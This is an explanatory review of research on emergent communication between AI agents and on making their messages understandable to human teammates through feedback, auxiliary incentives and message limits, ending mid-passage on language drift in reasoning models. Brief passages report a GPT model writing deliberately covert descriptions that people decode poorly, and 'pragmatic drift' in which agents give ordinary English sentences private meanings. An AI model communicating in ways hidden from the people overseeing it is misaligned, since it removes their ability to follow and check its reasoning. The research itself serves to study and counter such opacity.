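# Making Agent Communication Understandable to Human Teammates: Human Feedback, Incentives and Message Limits

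## How agents learn to communicate and why people struggle to follow them

Emergent communication is a message system that artificial agents develop during training because it raises their reward, with no meanings fixed in advance. An agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions, now nearly always with a neural network, and the reward is a number that training is meant to increase. Simulations of emergent communication go back to the 1990s. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes how deep learning later let researchers run them with photographs, long exchanges and moving agents instead of hand-built toy inputs. The resulting codes often work well for the agents but are usually opaque to people, which is a practical problem when a person has to work on the same team. Researchers have tried several ways of shaping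 the messages so that people can use them.

### A team working from partial views

Messages matter in these systems because no member of the team sees the whole situation. Researchers usually model this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which has a changing state, a partial observation of that state and a set of actions for each team member, a rule for how their joint actions change the state, and a reward. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) adds a set of possible messages for each member, who can be a program or a human.

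Picture several cars nearing a junction, each under the control of an agent that cannot see the other cars. One time step runs like this:

1. Observe. Each agent takes in its own position and route. Its network combines these with a memory of earlier steps into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
2. Send. The agent computes a message from its hidden state and broadcasts it.
3. Receive. Each agent merges the messages from the others, often by taking their average.
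4. Act. The agent drives on or brakes, with probabilities that depend on its observation, its memory and the merged message.
5. Collect the reward. The cars move, the team receives a shared reward (a penalty for a crash, say), and the next step begins.

In CommNet, a design by Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, the hidden state itself serves as the message. With $J$ agents, agent $j$ receives

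$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$$

where $h_{j'}$ is the hidden state of another agent. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$, the rule that turns what an agent knows into actions and messages, with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\gamma^{t} R_i(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ the joint action, $R_i$ the reward to agent $i$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. REINFORCE, a common training method, runs the game many times and makes the actions and messages that preceded a high reward more probable. Messages affect the sum only through the actions they bring about, so a code that people can read scores no higher than an unreadable one that leads to the same driving.

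### Vectors, tokens and self-play

A message may be continuous or discrete. A continuous message is a vector, a list of real numbers such as the hidden state above. It can carry a lot of information, and agents are easy to train with it because the error signal that adjusts the receiver's network can flow back through the message into the sender's. This in effect turns the team into one large network whose parts have access to each other's internal states, as Lazaridou and Baroni point out, but a human teammate can't have that kind of access.

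A discrete message consists of tokens, each an item from the agent's finite set of possible messages. Human words are discrete too, so tokens seem a more natural way to communicate with people. Most studies use one-hot tokens, which are lists of zeros with a single one. Every pair of one-hot tokens is equally far apart, and a token's form gives no hint of its meaning. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed prototype tokens instead. The agent still picks from a finite set, but each token is a learned point in a continuous space, so tokens with similar meanings can lie close together.

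Agents usually learn these codes in self-play, which means they train only with other agents. The reason is mostly practical. The CommNet models trained on about 8.6 million games, more than any panel of volunteers could play. But self-play gives agents no reason to adopt human habits. Karten and colleagues give the example of the AlphaGo family of Go programs. Versions that learned from human games were better at predicting human experts' moves, but versions that learned only through self-play were much stronger players, and human players described their style as "amazing, strange or alien".

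### The recurring test tasks

The same few small games recur throughout this literature. In *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, Brandizzi (2023) sorts them by whether communication is the whole task or a means to another goal.

Reference games belong to the first kind. A speaker describes a target, and a listener must pick it out from alternatives. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), both agents see two photographs, and the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends a single token, and both agents earn one point if the listener picks correctly. Tucker and colleagues used small pictures of animals and vehicles, and gave partial credit when the listener mistook one animal for another.

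In Predator-Prey, several predators with limited vision search a grid for a stationary prey. Karten and colleagues reduced the game to two players and called it Parent and Lost Child. The child sends a token indicating its location, and the parent has 20 steps to reach the child. A person can play either part. Predator-Prey also shows how closely communication depends on reward. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) rewarded the prey for every step it remained uncaught, and the prey learned to send nothing.

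In Traffic Junction, a task created by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, cars enter a crossing on a grid, follow fixed routes and choose at each step between gas and brake. The team loses 10 points for a collision and receives a penalty for waiting that grows a little with every step. Any game with a collision counts as a failure. Singh and colleagues removed the cars' vision so that the cars would have to rely on messages. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) cites success rates for this blind version of about 30% without communication and 93% with continuous messages.

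*Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (2019) introduced CerealBar, which, unlike the other games, uses ordinary English from the start. A leader and a follower move through a 3D landscape and collect sets of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number. The leader sees the whole board and writes instructions for the follower, who sees only what lies ahead and carries them out. In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) had a machine play the leader and people play the follower.

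### High reward without human meaning

Early reports of agents inventing readable, even language-like codes raised hopes that human-like communication would emerge on its own. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a game small enough to inspect completely. The game, Task & Talk, has 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent, A-BOT, sees an object. The other, Q-BOT, doesn't see it but knows which two attributes to report, such as colour and shape. They exchange tokens for two rounds, then Q-BOT guesses, and both receive +1 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and were tested on the rest.

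When each agent had 64 tokens, A-BOT mostly ignored Q-BOT and used pairs of tokens as serial numbers for whole objects, so the agents did not develop questions and answers. Both (14, 31) and (40, 1), for example, stood for the filled red triangle. Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three tokens for Q-BOT, one for each attribute, and twelve for A-BOT, one for each attribute value. The agents still did not use the tokens this way. Q-BOT used one token per pair of attributes, and the meaning of A-BOT's tokens changed with the round and the question. A readable code appeared only when A-BOT had four tokens and lost its memory between rounds. Q-BOT then had one token for "shape" and another for "colour", and A-BOT's token 1 always meant blue in reply to the colour question.

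| Setting in Task & Talk | Correct on objects seen in training | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens each | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 and 12 tokens | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 and 4 tokens, A-BOT without memory | 100% | 74.4% |

The middle column matters most. Training reward was perfect in every setting, so it was no help in telling the readable code from the serial numbers. The last column is based on only about thirteen held-out objects, and the researchers judged readability by inspecting the codes themselves, without testing whether outside participants could use them. Still, the result fits the more general point that many different codes can earn the same top reward.

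Training agents on photographs does not ensure that their tokens stand for the objects pictured. In the game of Lazaridou and colleagues, one type of speaker reached 99% success on pictures of 463 kinds of object with two tokens. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt that game, trained agents on photographs and then tested them on random noise. The agents succeeded 95% of the time, where chance was 50%. They still succeeded 87% of the time after training on a harder version in which speaker and listener saw different photographs of the same things. Their tokens evidently carried some comparison between low-level properties of the two inputs, rather than meanings such as "dog" or "car". Lazaridou and Baroni conclude that agents will develop a code sufficient for the task, and that it is "wishful thinking" to hope for further desirable features.

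*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still lists alignment with human understanding as a notable gap in the literature. Models that start out with human language can also become hard for people to follow. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people tried to identify which of ten invented flags a GPT model had described. They chose correctly 85% of the time from natural descriptions, 43% from descriptions meant to be efficient and 31% from descriptions meant to be covert. The efficient descriptions had one word where the others had five, so brevity may explain part of the drop from 85% to 43%. But a GPT listener did better than the human participants in all three conditions.

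### Informative, comprehensible and usable messages

Claims that agents "communicate well" conflate three properties that need separate tests: whether the messages carry information, whether a person can extract that information, and whether the messages improve the team's performance.

A message is informative if it depends on what the sender observes or is about to do. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call this positive signalling, and one way to measure it is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its next action $a$:

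$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The value is zero when the message gives an observer no information about the action. Positive listening, by contrast, requires that the message change what the receiver does. Lowe and colleagues trained agents on simple two-player payoff games and found cases where messages predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. To detect listening, they propose intervening by swapping in each possible message and measuring how far the receiver's choice of action shifts. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) argues that agents can learn to coordinate even without interpreting the messages the same way.

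A message is comprehensible if a person can recover what the agent meant to convey, as judged by what the person then chooses or does. Tucker and colleagues, for example, showed participants eight tokens as labelled points on a plane, added an unlabelled ninth, and asked which of two pictures it referred to. Studies sometimes use a trained classifier, or probe, instead of a person. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), a probe identified an agent's situation from its emergent symbols 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 100% with a human-designed code. The symbols therefore carried information about the situation, but the probe's accuracy doesn't measure how well a person would have understood them.

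Usability is whether a mixed team does its task better, faster or with less effort because of the messages. Comprehension does not guarantee it. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), twelve people worked with an agent that sent a message before every physical action, one that never sent any, and one that sent them only when its planner rated them worthwhile. In interviews, people reported that the constant messages disrupted their work, while silence left the agent's intentions unclear. Messages can also be usable when people don't understand them directly. In the Traffic Junction experiment of Karten and colleagues, people saw the agents' tokens only after software had translated them into warning triangles on a map. A good result there supports the combination of messages and translation, but gives little evidence about whether anyone could learn the code.

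Studies differ in which of these properties they measure, and the measures are not interchangeable.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reward | Points or success rate in self-play | Coordination among the agents |
| Dependence measures and probes | How well messages predict observations or actions | Information in the messages |
| Similarity to reference text | Overlap with sentences people wrote for the same situation | Likeness to human wording |
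| Human choices | The picture, place or path a person picks after a message | Comprehension |
| Team task success | Games completed, steps taken, crashes or score with a person on the team | Usability |
| Response time | Seconds before a person acts or replies | Effort, indirectly |
| Ratings | Yes/no answers, or scores on a scale such as 1 to 7 | People's opinion of the agent and its messages |

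Similarity to reference text is easy to compute, but Kojima and colleagues found two standard similarity scores, BLEU and BERTScore, unreliable for judging instructions. They looked instead at whether people visited the intended cards, how close their path came to the planned one, and how many points the pair scored in the game. They also asked people whether they had followed the instruction correctly. People can sincerely answer yes after doing something the system did not intend, so ratings cannot replace a record of behaviour. Behaviour can also mislead, because people compensate for poor instructions. A follower given a vague instruction may wander until the right card comes into view, and the message then counts as successful. Response time is ambiguous too, because a quick reply can come from an easy decision or a guess.

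### Ways to intervene and ways to test them

If task reward doesn't depend on whether people understand the messages, training needs another way to encourage understandable communication. With human feedback, people may rate messages during training, or the system may use implicit feedback, a learning signal taken from how people act on a message. An auxiliary incentive is a reward or loss added to the task reward to influence how agents communicate. Many such incentives are used for grounding, which means tying messages to observations or human words so that they have a shared meaning. Tucker and colleagues, for example, mixed 100 labelled examples into self-play and penalised the agent for departing from them. Such incentives also help against language drift, the loss of ordinary human meaning when agents that start from human language train further on task reward. Message limits restrict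 the communication channel. Kottur and colleagues limited vocabulary and memory. Other researchers aim for sparsity, in which agents send messages at only some of the available moments, and set a communication budget between 0 and 1 for the share of moments an agent may use.

The evidence for these methods comes from five kinds of study. Mathematical analysis can prove which codes maximise reward under stated assumptions about noise, costs and listeners, but it can't prove that people meet those assumptions. Simulations can compare many designs over millions of games, but they often train or evaluate agents with a stand-in listener, a model that replaces the person, and their results about comprehension are only as good as that model. Experiments with people test comprehension and usability directly, usually with agents that have finished training and participants who spend a short session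 learning the task. Training on human responses lets people's behaviour change the messages, but on a much smaller scale than simulation. The main study, by Kojima and colleagues, included 1,445 games. Language-model studies start from text that people can already read, so their main open question is whether a message reliably reflects the information the model has or what it is about to do.

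## Theory: which codes a reward favours

A reward favours one code over another only if the two score differently. Suppose a speaker has nine tokens and must tell a listener which of nine places is the target. The channel adds no noise, and the reward doesn't penalise the use of any token. Any code that gives each place its own token then earns the full reward, as long as the listener knows the code. There are 9! = 362,880 such codes. One of them may be the code a person would guess, such as numbering the places from left to right, but it earns the same reward as the others.

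### Equally good codes that do not match

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define this kind of symmetry for team games in general. A symmetry $\phi$ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards of the game unchanged. If both partners relabel in the same way, their expected reward $J$ stays the same:

$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2) = J(\phi(\pi^1),\phi(\pi^2))$$

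If only one of them does, the reward can fall sharply. In the nine-place game, a listener from a different training run would find one place in nine on average, no better than guessing.

Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, pairs each agent with a randomly relabelled copy of its partner:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))$$

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and win only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and one pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so separately trained agents usually pick different levers. Other-Play settles on the 0.9 lever because it is the only one a stranger can single out. Choosing at random among the other nine would earn about 0.11 points on average.

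Nine free, noiseless tokens are interchangeable, so under random relabelling a single message gives the listener no information, and Other-Play cannot help. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by making the tokens unequal. The speaker is a robot that communicates by moving, longer movements use more energy, and some intentions come up more often than others. The best code then gives the lowest-energy signals to the most frequent intentions. If three places come up 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and three tokens use 0, 1 and 2 units of energy, this code uses 0.5 units on average, and every other assignment uses more. A person who knew the energy requirements and frequencies could in principle work out the same code. But if two signals use the same amount of energy, their meanings become interchangeable again.

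Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that Other-Play can still leave several incompatible solutions tied. A shared tie-breaking rule makes the method optimal, but they point out that this line of research set out to avoid arbitrary agreements between the players. People often break such ties with outside knowledge, such as which landmark in a city is the obvious meeting point, but these models exclude that knowledge by assumption.

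### Which meanings share a token

If there are more situations than tokens, some situations must share one, and the objective affects which. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, compare two common objectives. One is discrimination, the objective of a reference game. In reconstruction, the listener produces its own estimate of the input and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance from the original. They call a code semantically consistent if inputs with the same message are, on average, more alike than inputs in general:

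$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid m)\big] < \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

With a listener flexible enough to learn any rule, and at least one consistent code available to the speaker, every optimal code for reconstruction is consistent. Discrimination gives no such guarantee. With one wrong candidate drawn at random, the best speaker minimises

$$\sum_m P(m)^2$$

where $P(m)$ is how often message $m$ occurs. The meanings of the messages do not appear in this expression. Take ten tokens and assign each to a random tenth of a photo collection. The two candidates share a token one time in ten, the listener then has to guess, and the pair succeeds 95% of the time. Ten sensible categories of equal size would earn the same 95%. This helps to explain why the agents of Bouchacourt and Baroni also succeeded with random noise.

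By the theorem, arbitrary groupings can be optimal, but training need not find them. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes. Compared with random groupings of the same sizes, inputs that shared a message varied 48% less after reconstruction training and 18% less after discrimination training. Although their messages were less coherent, the discrimination agents picked the correct target from 41 candidates 62% of the time, against 32% for the reconstruction agents. Both the theorem and the measurement use distance between inputs as a measure of difference in meaning, which is doubtful for raw pixels.

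### Noise and unequal mistakes

Noise gives the form of a token a purpose, because the listener may mistake one token for another that resembles it. Tucker and colleagues analysed this case in the 2021 paper that introduced prototype tokens. Their model has four parts:

1. A set $T$ of $z$ tokens. Each token $t_i$ is a point in $c$ dimensions, with coordinates between 0 and 1.
2. A speaker, who sends token $t_i$ with probability $p_i$.
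3. A noisy channel, which delivers $m = t_i + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random and averages zero.
4. A listener, who works out how probable each token is given $m$ and makes the choice with the highest expected reward.

The reward matrix $R$ contains the payoff $R_{ij}$ for every combination of a sent token $i$ and a chosen token $j$. The best token set is

$$T^* = \arg\max_T \sum_i p_i\, \mathbb{E}_{m \mid t_i}\big[R_{i,\,j^*(m)}\big], \qquad j^*(m)=\arg\max_j \sum_k R_{kj}\,P(t_k \mid m)$$

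Now suppose that all tokens are equally likely, that only the exact answer pays, that there are as many dimensions as tokens, and that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction. Only the risk of confusion then matters, and Tucker and colleagues reduce the problem to pushing the tokens apart:

$$T^* = \arg\max_T \sum_i \sum_{j\neq i} \lVert t_i - t_j\rVert^2$$

One-hot tokens are a solution, but the proof shows only that they are a local optimum, meaning that no small shift of the tokens improves the score. With four tokens in four dimensions, the corners 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111 score higher than the one-hot set, since no pair is closer together and two pairs are farther apart. The sum of squared distances is also only a rough measure of confusion, because with three tokens, a set in which two are identical can score as high as the one-hot set.

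The case for one-hot tokens weakens further when the assumptions change. Tucker and colleagues simulate two counter-examples with three tokens. In one, confusing tokens 1 and 2 carries no penalty, and placing them at the same point, far from token 3, raises the average reward from 0.91 to 0.96. In the other, token 3 is almost never needed, and moving the two common tokens to opposite corners raises the reward from 0.92 to 0.96. If the channel has three dimensions but there are nine places to name, one-hot tokens can name only three of them.

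A small example shows why unequal mistakes favour clusters. Imagine four places in two nearby pairs. The listener earns 1 for the right place, 0.75 for its near neighbour and 0 for either distant place, the same payoffs that Tucker and colleagues used for pictures of animals and vehicles. Assume that the listener errs 30% of the time under either layout. If the tokens are equally far apart, the errors spread evenly, with 0.1 on each wrong place:

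$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.775$$

If neighbouring places have similar tokens, most errors should fall on the neighbour. Assume 0.25 there and 0.05 on the distant pair:

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.8875$$

These error rates are illustrative assumptions. In practice, moving two tokens closer together also makes them easier to confuse, so total errors may rise and reduce the gain. If a near miss received no reward, both layouts would have an expected reward of 0.7.

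### How agents learn prototype tokens

To let training find such layouts, Tucker and colleagues split the production of a message into a choice and a position. The speaker's network first gives each of the $z$ tokens a probability $q_i$. The program adds a random number $g_i$ to each log-probability and takes the highest total, which amounts to drawing a token at random according to those probabilities. The result is a one-hot list $d$. Multiplying $d$ by a learnable matrix $T$ then picks out one row, and that row is the message:

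$$d = \text{one-hot}\big(\arg\max_i\,[g_i + \log q_i]\big), \qquad t = d\,T$$

The training error signal cannot pass through a hard choice of token, so the program replaces that choice with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, when it calculates how to adjust the network. Training can then change both which token the speaker picks and where each token lies.

Tucker and colleagues compared prototype and one-hot tokens in a simulated world where a speaker sees a target landmark and a listener must move to it. The reward is negative and rises towards zero as the listener gets closer. The scores are medians over five training runs.

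| Task | Noise level in training | Channel dimensions | Prototype tokens | One-hot tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks, equally likely | 0.9 | 9 | −124 | −201 |
| Three landmarks, one of them rare | 0.9 | 9 | −100 | −136 |
| Nine landmarks | 0 | 3 | −60 | −96 |
| Nine landmarks | 0 | 9 | −65 | −66 |
| Nine landmarks | 0.5 | 9 | −100 | −132 |

The gaps appear where the analysis predicts them. With nine dimensions and no noise, the two kinds of token do equally well. With noise, the prototype tokens for the nine landmarks gathered in three clusters that matched the three groups of landmarks on the map. This made the tokens more robust but less precise. The prototype agents scored −100, close to the −96 that one-hot agents earned with only three tokens, and in both cases the listener treated each group of landmarks as a single point. According to the paper's appendix, the evaluation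 was free of noise, so the scores reflect what the teams had learned under noise, not how well they coped with it afterwards.

In another task, the landmarks could appear anywhere, and prototype tokens did no better than one-hot tokens (−114 against −112). But when the listener received the midpoint of two tokens, it tended to go to the midpoint of the two places they stood for.

Tucker and colleagues also tested whether noise and partial credit affect how well listeners understand new words. Given an embedding (a numerical representation) of an English class name, listeners chose between pictures from two classes absent from training. They chose correctly 58% of the time after training with both noise and partial credit, and 53% to 55% of the time after training without one or both. Chance was 50%, so the effect is in the predicted direction but small. This result does not show whether people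 can read the layout of prototype tokens, which experiments with participants address.

### Utility, informativeness and complexity

Noise and partial credit shape a code through the task. A more direct approach is to write the desired properties into the training objective. Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, train agents to maximise

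$$\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}[U(x,y)] \;-\; \lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(b_x \,\Vert\, \hat b_m)\big] \;-\; \lambda_C\, I(x;m)$$

Here $x$ is what the speaker observes, $m$ the message and $y$ the listener's action. The weights $\lambda_U$, $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_C$ set the importance of three quantities:

- Utility, $U(x,y)$, is the ordinary task reward.
- Informativeness is how well a listener can recover the speaker's belief $b_x$ from the message alone, whatever the task. The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures the gap between that belief and the reconstructed one, $\hat b_m$, so a smaller value means a more informative message. In practice, the agents minimise the squared error of a decoder network that tries to rebuild the input.
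- Complexity, $I(x;m)$, is the mutual information between input and message, or roughly the number of bits the code uses. Naming nine equally likely places takes about 3.2 bits, and naming only which of three groups a place belongs to takes about 1.6.

Utility and informativeness can favour different codes. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the work, gives the example of a passenger who has two words for telling an inattentive driver about the angle of the steering wheel. If the only task is to keep the car straight, the best words are "straight" and "veering". If the goal is for the driver to estimate the angle as closely as possible, the best words split the circle in half, as "left" and "right" would. "Left" and "right" are less useful for keeping the car straight but could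 help with other tasks, such as making a turn.

Raising the penalty on complexity made the codes coarser. In the nine-landmark task, the speaker always had nine tokens available but used fewer as the penalty grew, and the listener stopped at fewer places. Raising the weight on informativeness made teams learn faster and reach higher rewards. In the 2025 study, it also helped agents communicate about photographs of kinds of object they had never seen in training.

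Tucker, Levy and colleagues tested how closely the agents' communication resembled human language by comparing their names for 330 colour samples with naming data from 110 languages. On a measure of dissimilarity, where lower is better, agents trained for utility alone scored 0.42 and agents trained on all three terms scored 0.16. Part of this gap arose because the utility-only agents converged on a narrow range of codes, while human languages differ widely in how finely they divide colours. One-hot agents trained on all three terms also scored 0.16, so the human-like colour categories came from the objective, and the continuous token space contributed little to them. The continuous space did bring more reward at the same complexity.

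More informative messages are not always more human-like. The 2025 study compared distances between agents' messages about photographs with distances between embeddings of the English names people had given the photographs. The match was best when the messages were about as informative as the English names, and it worsened as the messages became more informative. People in these studies supplied the names but did not use the agents' messages, so the results show resemblance to human naming but not whether people could understand the messages.

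*The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* (2026) describes a simpler version of the trade-off, in a model that rewards short messages and correct selections. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) reports that emergent codes tend to have low entropy relative to how well they prepare a model for learning human language. Low entropy means that the choice of message is fairly predictable. Tucker and colleagues add a small entropy penalty to break ties between otherwise equal solutions. This penalty can favour a code with fewer common tokens, but the objective is unchanged if two tokens swap both their meanings and their positions.

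### When reward alone yields a single message

An objective may have good solutions that training never reaches. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), a speaker sees worked examples of a grid transformation and sends eight symbols to a second network, which must apply the transformation to a new grid without having seen the examples. When the agents learned from reward alone, with easy and hard transformations mixed from the start, the speaker came to send nearly the same message whatever it saw. The pair solved only 2.3% of new three-step transformations.

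This outcome sustains itself because once the message carries no information, the listener learns to ignore it, and the speaker then gains nothing by varying it. Adding a term that rewards messages for depending on the input raised the success rate to 15.0%, and starting with single-step transformations worked about as well (15.8%). But with a different set of transformations the code never collapsed, and Capone could not predict which sets were at risk.

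The kind of learning signal also affected the messages. In a test with 239 families of rules, a speaker trained on reward used only about 50 distinct messages, and a decoder could identify the family from the message 9% of the time. When the listener's error signal flowed back into the speaker, the decoder succeeded 42% of the time, and messages about the same family were often similar. People can't send back such a signal, so if Capone's result carries over, agents that learn only from whether people succeed may tend to use a few broad labels.

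### What a well-structured code leaves open

Structure makes a code easier to learn because a person who knows some of the tokens can infer the meaning of others, but it doesn't fully determine which token means what. Suppose that the nine places form three groups of three and that the tokens do too. Requiring each group of places to share a group of tokens reduces the 362,880 possible codes to 1,296. If only the grouping affects the reward, all of these earn the same reward. Similarly, rotating or mirroring a whole map of tokens changes what each position means but keeps every distance the same. To settle the meanings, someone has to supply a few labelled examples, or training has to tie the tokens to human words.

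The noisy-channel analysis also assumes an idealised listener that knows every token, its frequency and the noise level, and calculates the best response without effort. None of the theorems models human memory or attention. A person has to learn the tokens, may forget them, and may be distracted when a message arrives. Gaussian noise could stand in for some of these errors, but nobody derived it from how people confuse or forget symbols. The complexity term counts bits, but two codes with the same number of bits can differ greatly in how hard they are to memorise.

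## Simulations that tie agent messages to human language

The most direct way to make agents' messages understandable to people is to start from human language. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes the usual two stages. Agents first learn to write ordinary sentences by predicting the next word in human text. They then practise a task together and train only on how well they complete it. Language drift sets in during this second stage.

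### Early remedies for language drift

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a translation game in which drift is easy to measure. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a partner translates that English into German. Both agents first learned from transcripts of TED talks, then trained together on photo captions. The French-to-English agent's reward was the log-probability its partner gave the correct German sentence, so the quality of the English affected the reward only through its effect on the German translation. Lee and colleagues scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with a reference text, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

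Training on this reward alone raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 and lowered the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. The English messages repeated some words ("table table table") and dropped others. In 15 of the 35 sentences where the reference had "child", one model wrote "punk" instead, although nothing in its training data connected the two words. Its partner still produced the right German word, *Kind*.

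Lee and colleagues then added two auxiliary incentives to the reward for an English message $m$:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German}\mid m) + \beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(m) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{image}\mid m)$$

The first term is the task reward. The $\beta_{LM}$ term rewards messages to which a separate language model assigns high probability, which favours fluent English. The $\beta_G$ term rewards messages that a separate retrieval model can match to the photograph the caption describes. Fluency alone constrains meaning only weakly, because an agent could send "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion.

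| Training of the French-to-English agent | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None after the TED talks, for either agent | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| None, but its partner goes on training | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task reward and image match | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task reward and fluency (model of Wikipedia text) | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Task reward, fluency (Wikipedia) and image match | 23.7 | 27.9 |
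| Task reward, fluency (model of captions) and image match | 26.2 | 27.9 |

The fluency reward recovered most of the lost English, and the image reward added a smaller gain. BLEU probably understates the value of the images, since it mainly measures wording. In this game, the agents constrained to keep their English readable also produced better German than the unconstrained ones. But no person read the messages, and the image reward needs a picture for every sentence.

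Another remedy is to keep returning to human examples. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents should learn first from human data or from each other, through self-play. Learning from human data first worked better. In a small test with ten words, agents taught four of them used self-play to find sensible meanings for the rest. Agents that began with self-play invented a complete code, and the human data they learned from later corrected only the words it covered. Several words then shared a meaning, and the code no longer solved the task.

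With English image captions, alternating between self-play and training on human examples worked better than one long block of each. Most rounds of self-play temporarily made the agents worse at English, but the next round of human examples more than made up for it. Lowe and colleagues measured how well agents understood English by testing whether they could pick the right picture from a caption that a person had written. The results don't show how well people would understand the agents.

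In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) copy the pretrained agent, train the copy on the task for a while, have the original imitate sentences the copy produces, and repeat the cycle. This method requires neither outside judges nor fresh human data. In their experiments, it both reduced drift and improved task scores.

### What happened when people listened

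*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) compared several remedies and, unusually, tested them with people. The task was a reference game with two cartoon scenes. During training, the listener was another agent, which in most experiments learned together with the speaker. After training, people took the listener's place and made 400 choices for each type of speaker.

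Most of the speakers started from a captioning model trained to describe a scene without seeing the alternative. The simplest way to adapt this model is to fine-tune it on the task reward. To limit drift, Lazaridou and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the pretrained model (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence). Without the penalty, one message was mostly the word "camping"; with it, the speaker wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but wrong. Another speaker trained on captions and the task reward at the same time.

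The reranker they propose leaves the captioning model unchanged. The model generates 20 captions for the target, and a small additional network learns from the reward which one to send, so the reward can't change how the speaker forms sentences. The most successful version weighs a caption's probability against a prediction of which scene a listener would choose after reading it.

| Speaker (harder pairs of scenes) | Success with the agent it trained with | Success with people |
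|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no task reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model fine-tuned on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Best reranker | 83% | 86% |

Success with the training partner did not predict success with people. People did no better than chance with the speaker that scored highest among agents. Fine-tuning the captioning model on reward made it less useful to people, with or without the penalty. Only the rerankers improved on the plain captions.

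Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three forms of drift. In structural drift, sentences stop being fluent. In semantic drift, words stop fitting what they describe, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift is harder to detect because the message is in good English and describes the picture accurately, but the speaker and listener give it a meaning that a person would not.

To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, the partner agent succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When training also adjusted the networks that both agents used to process the pictures, the agent's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. The partner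 agent still chose correctly, perhaps because the two agents had come to use the sentence for a yellow hat or for darker pixels. Penalties on wording cannot catch this kind of drift because the captions are still normal human sentences.

### Does a limit on drift cost reward?

Language drift has returned in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer and train on whether the final answer is correct. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as

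$$LD(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(P_{HL}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

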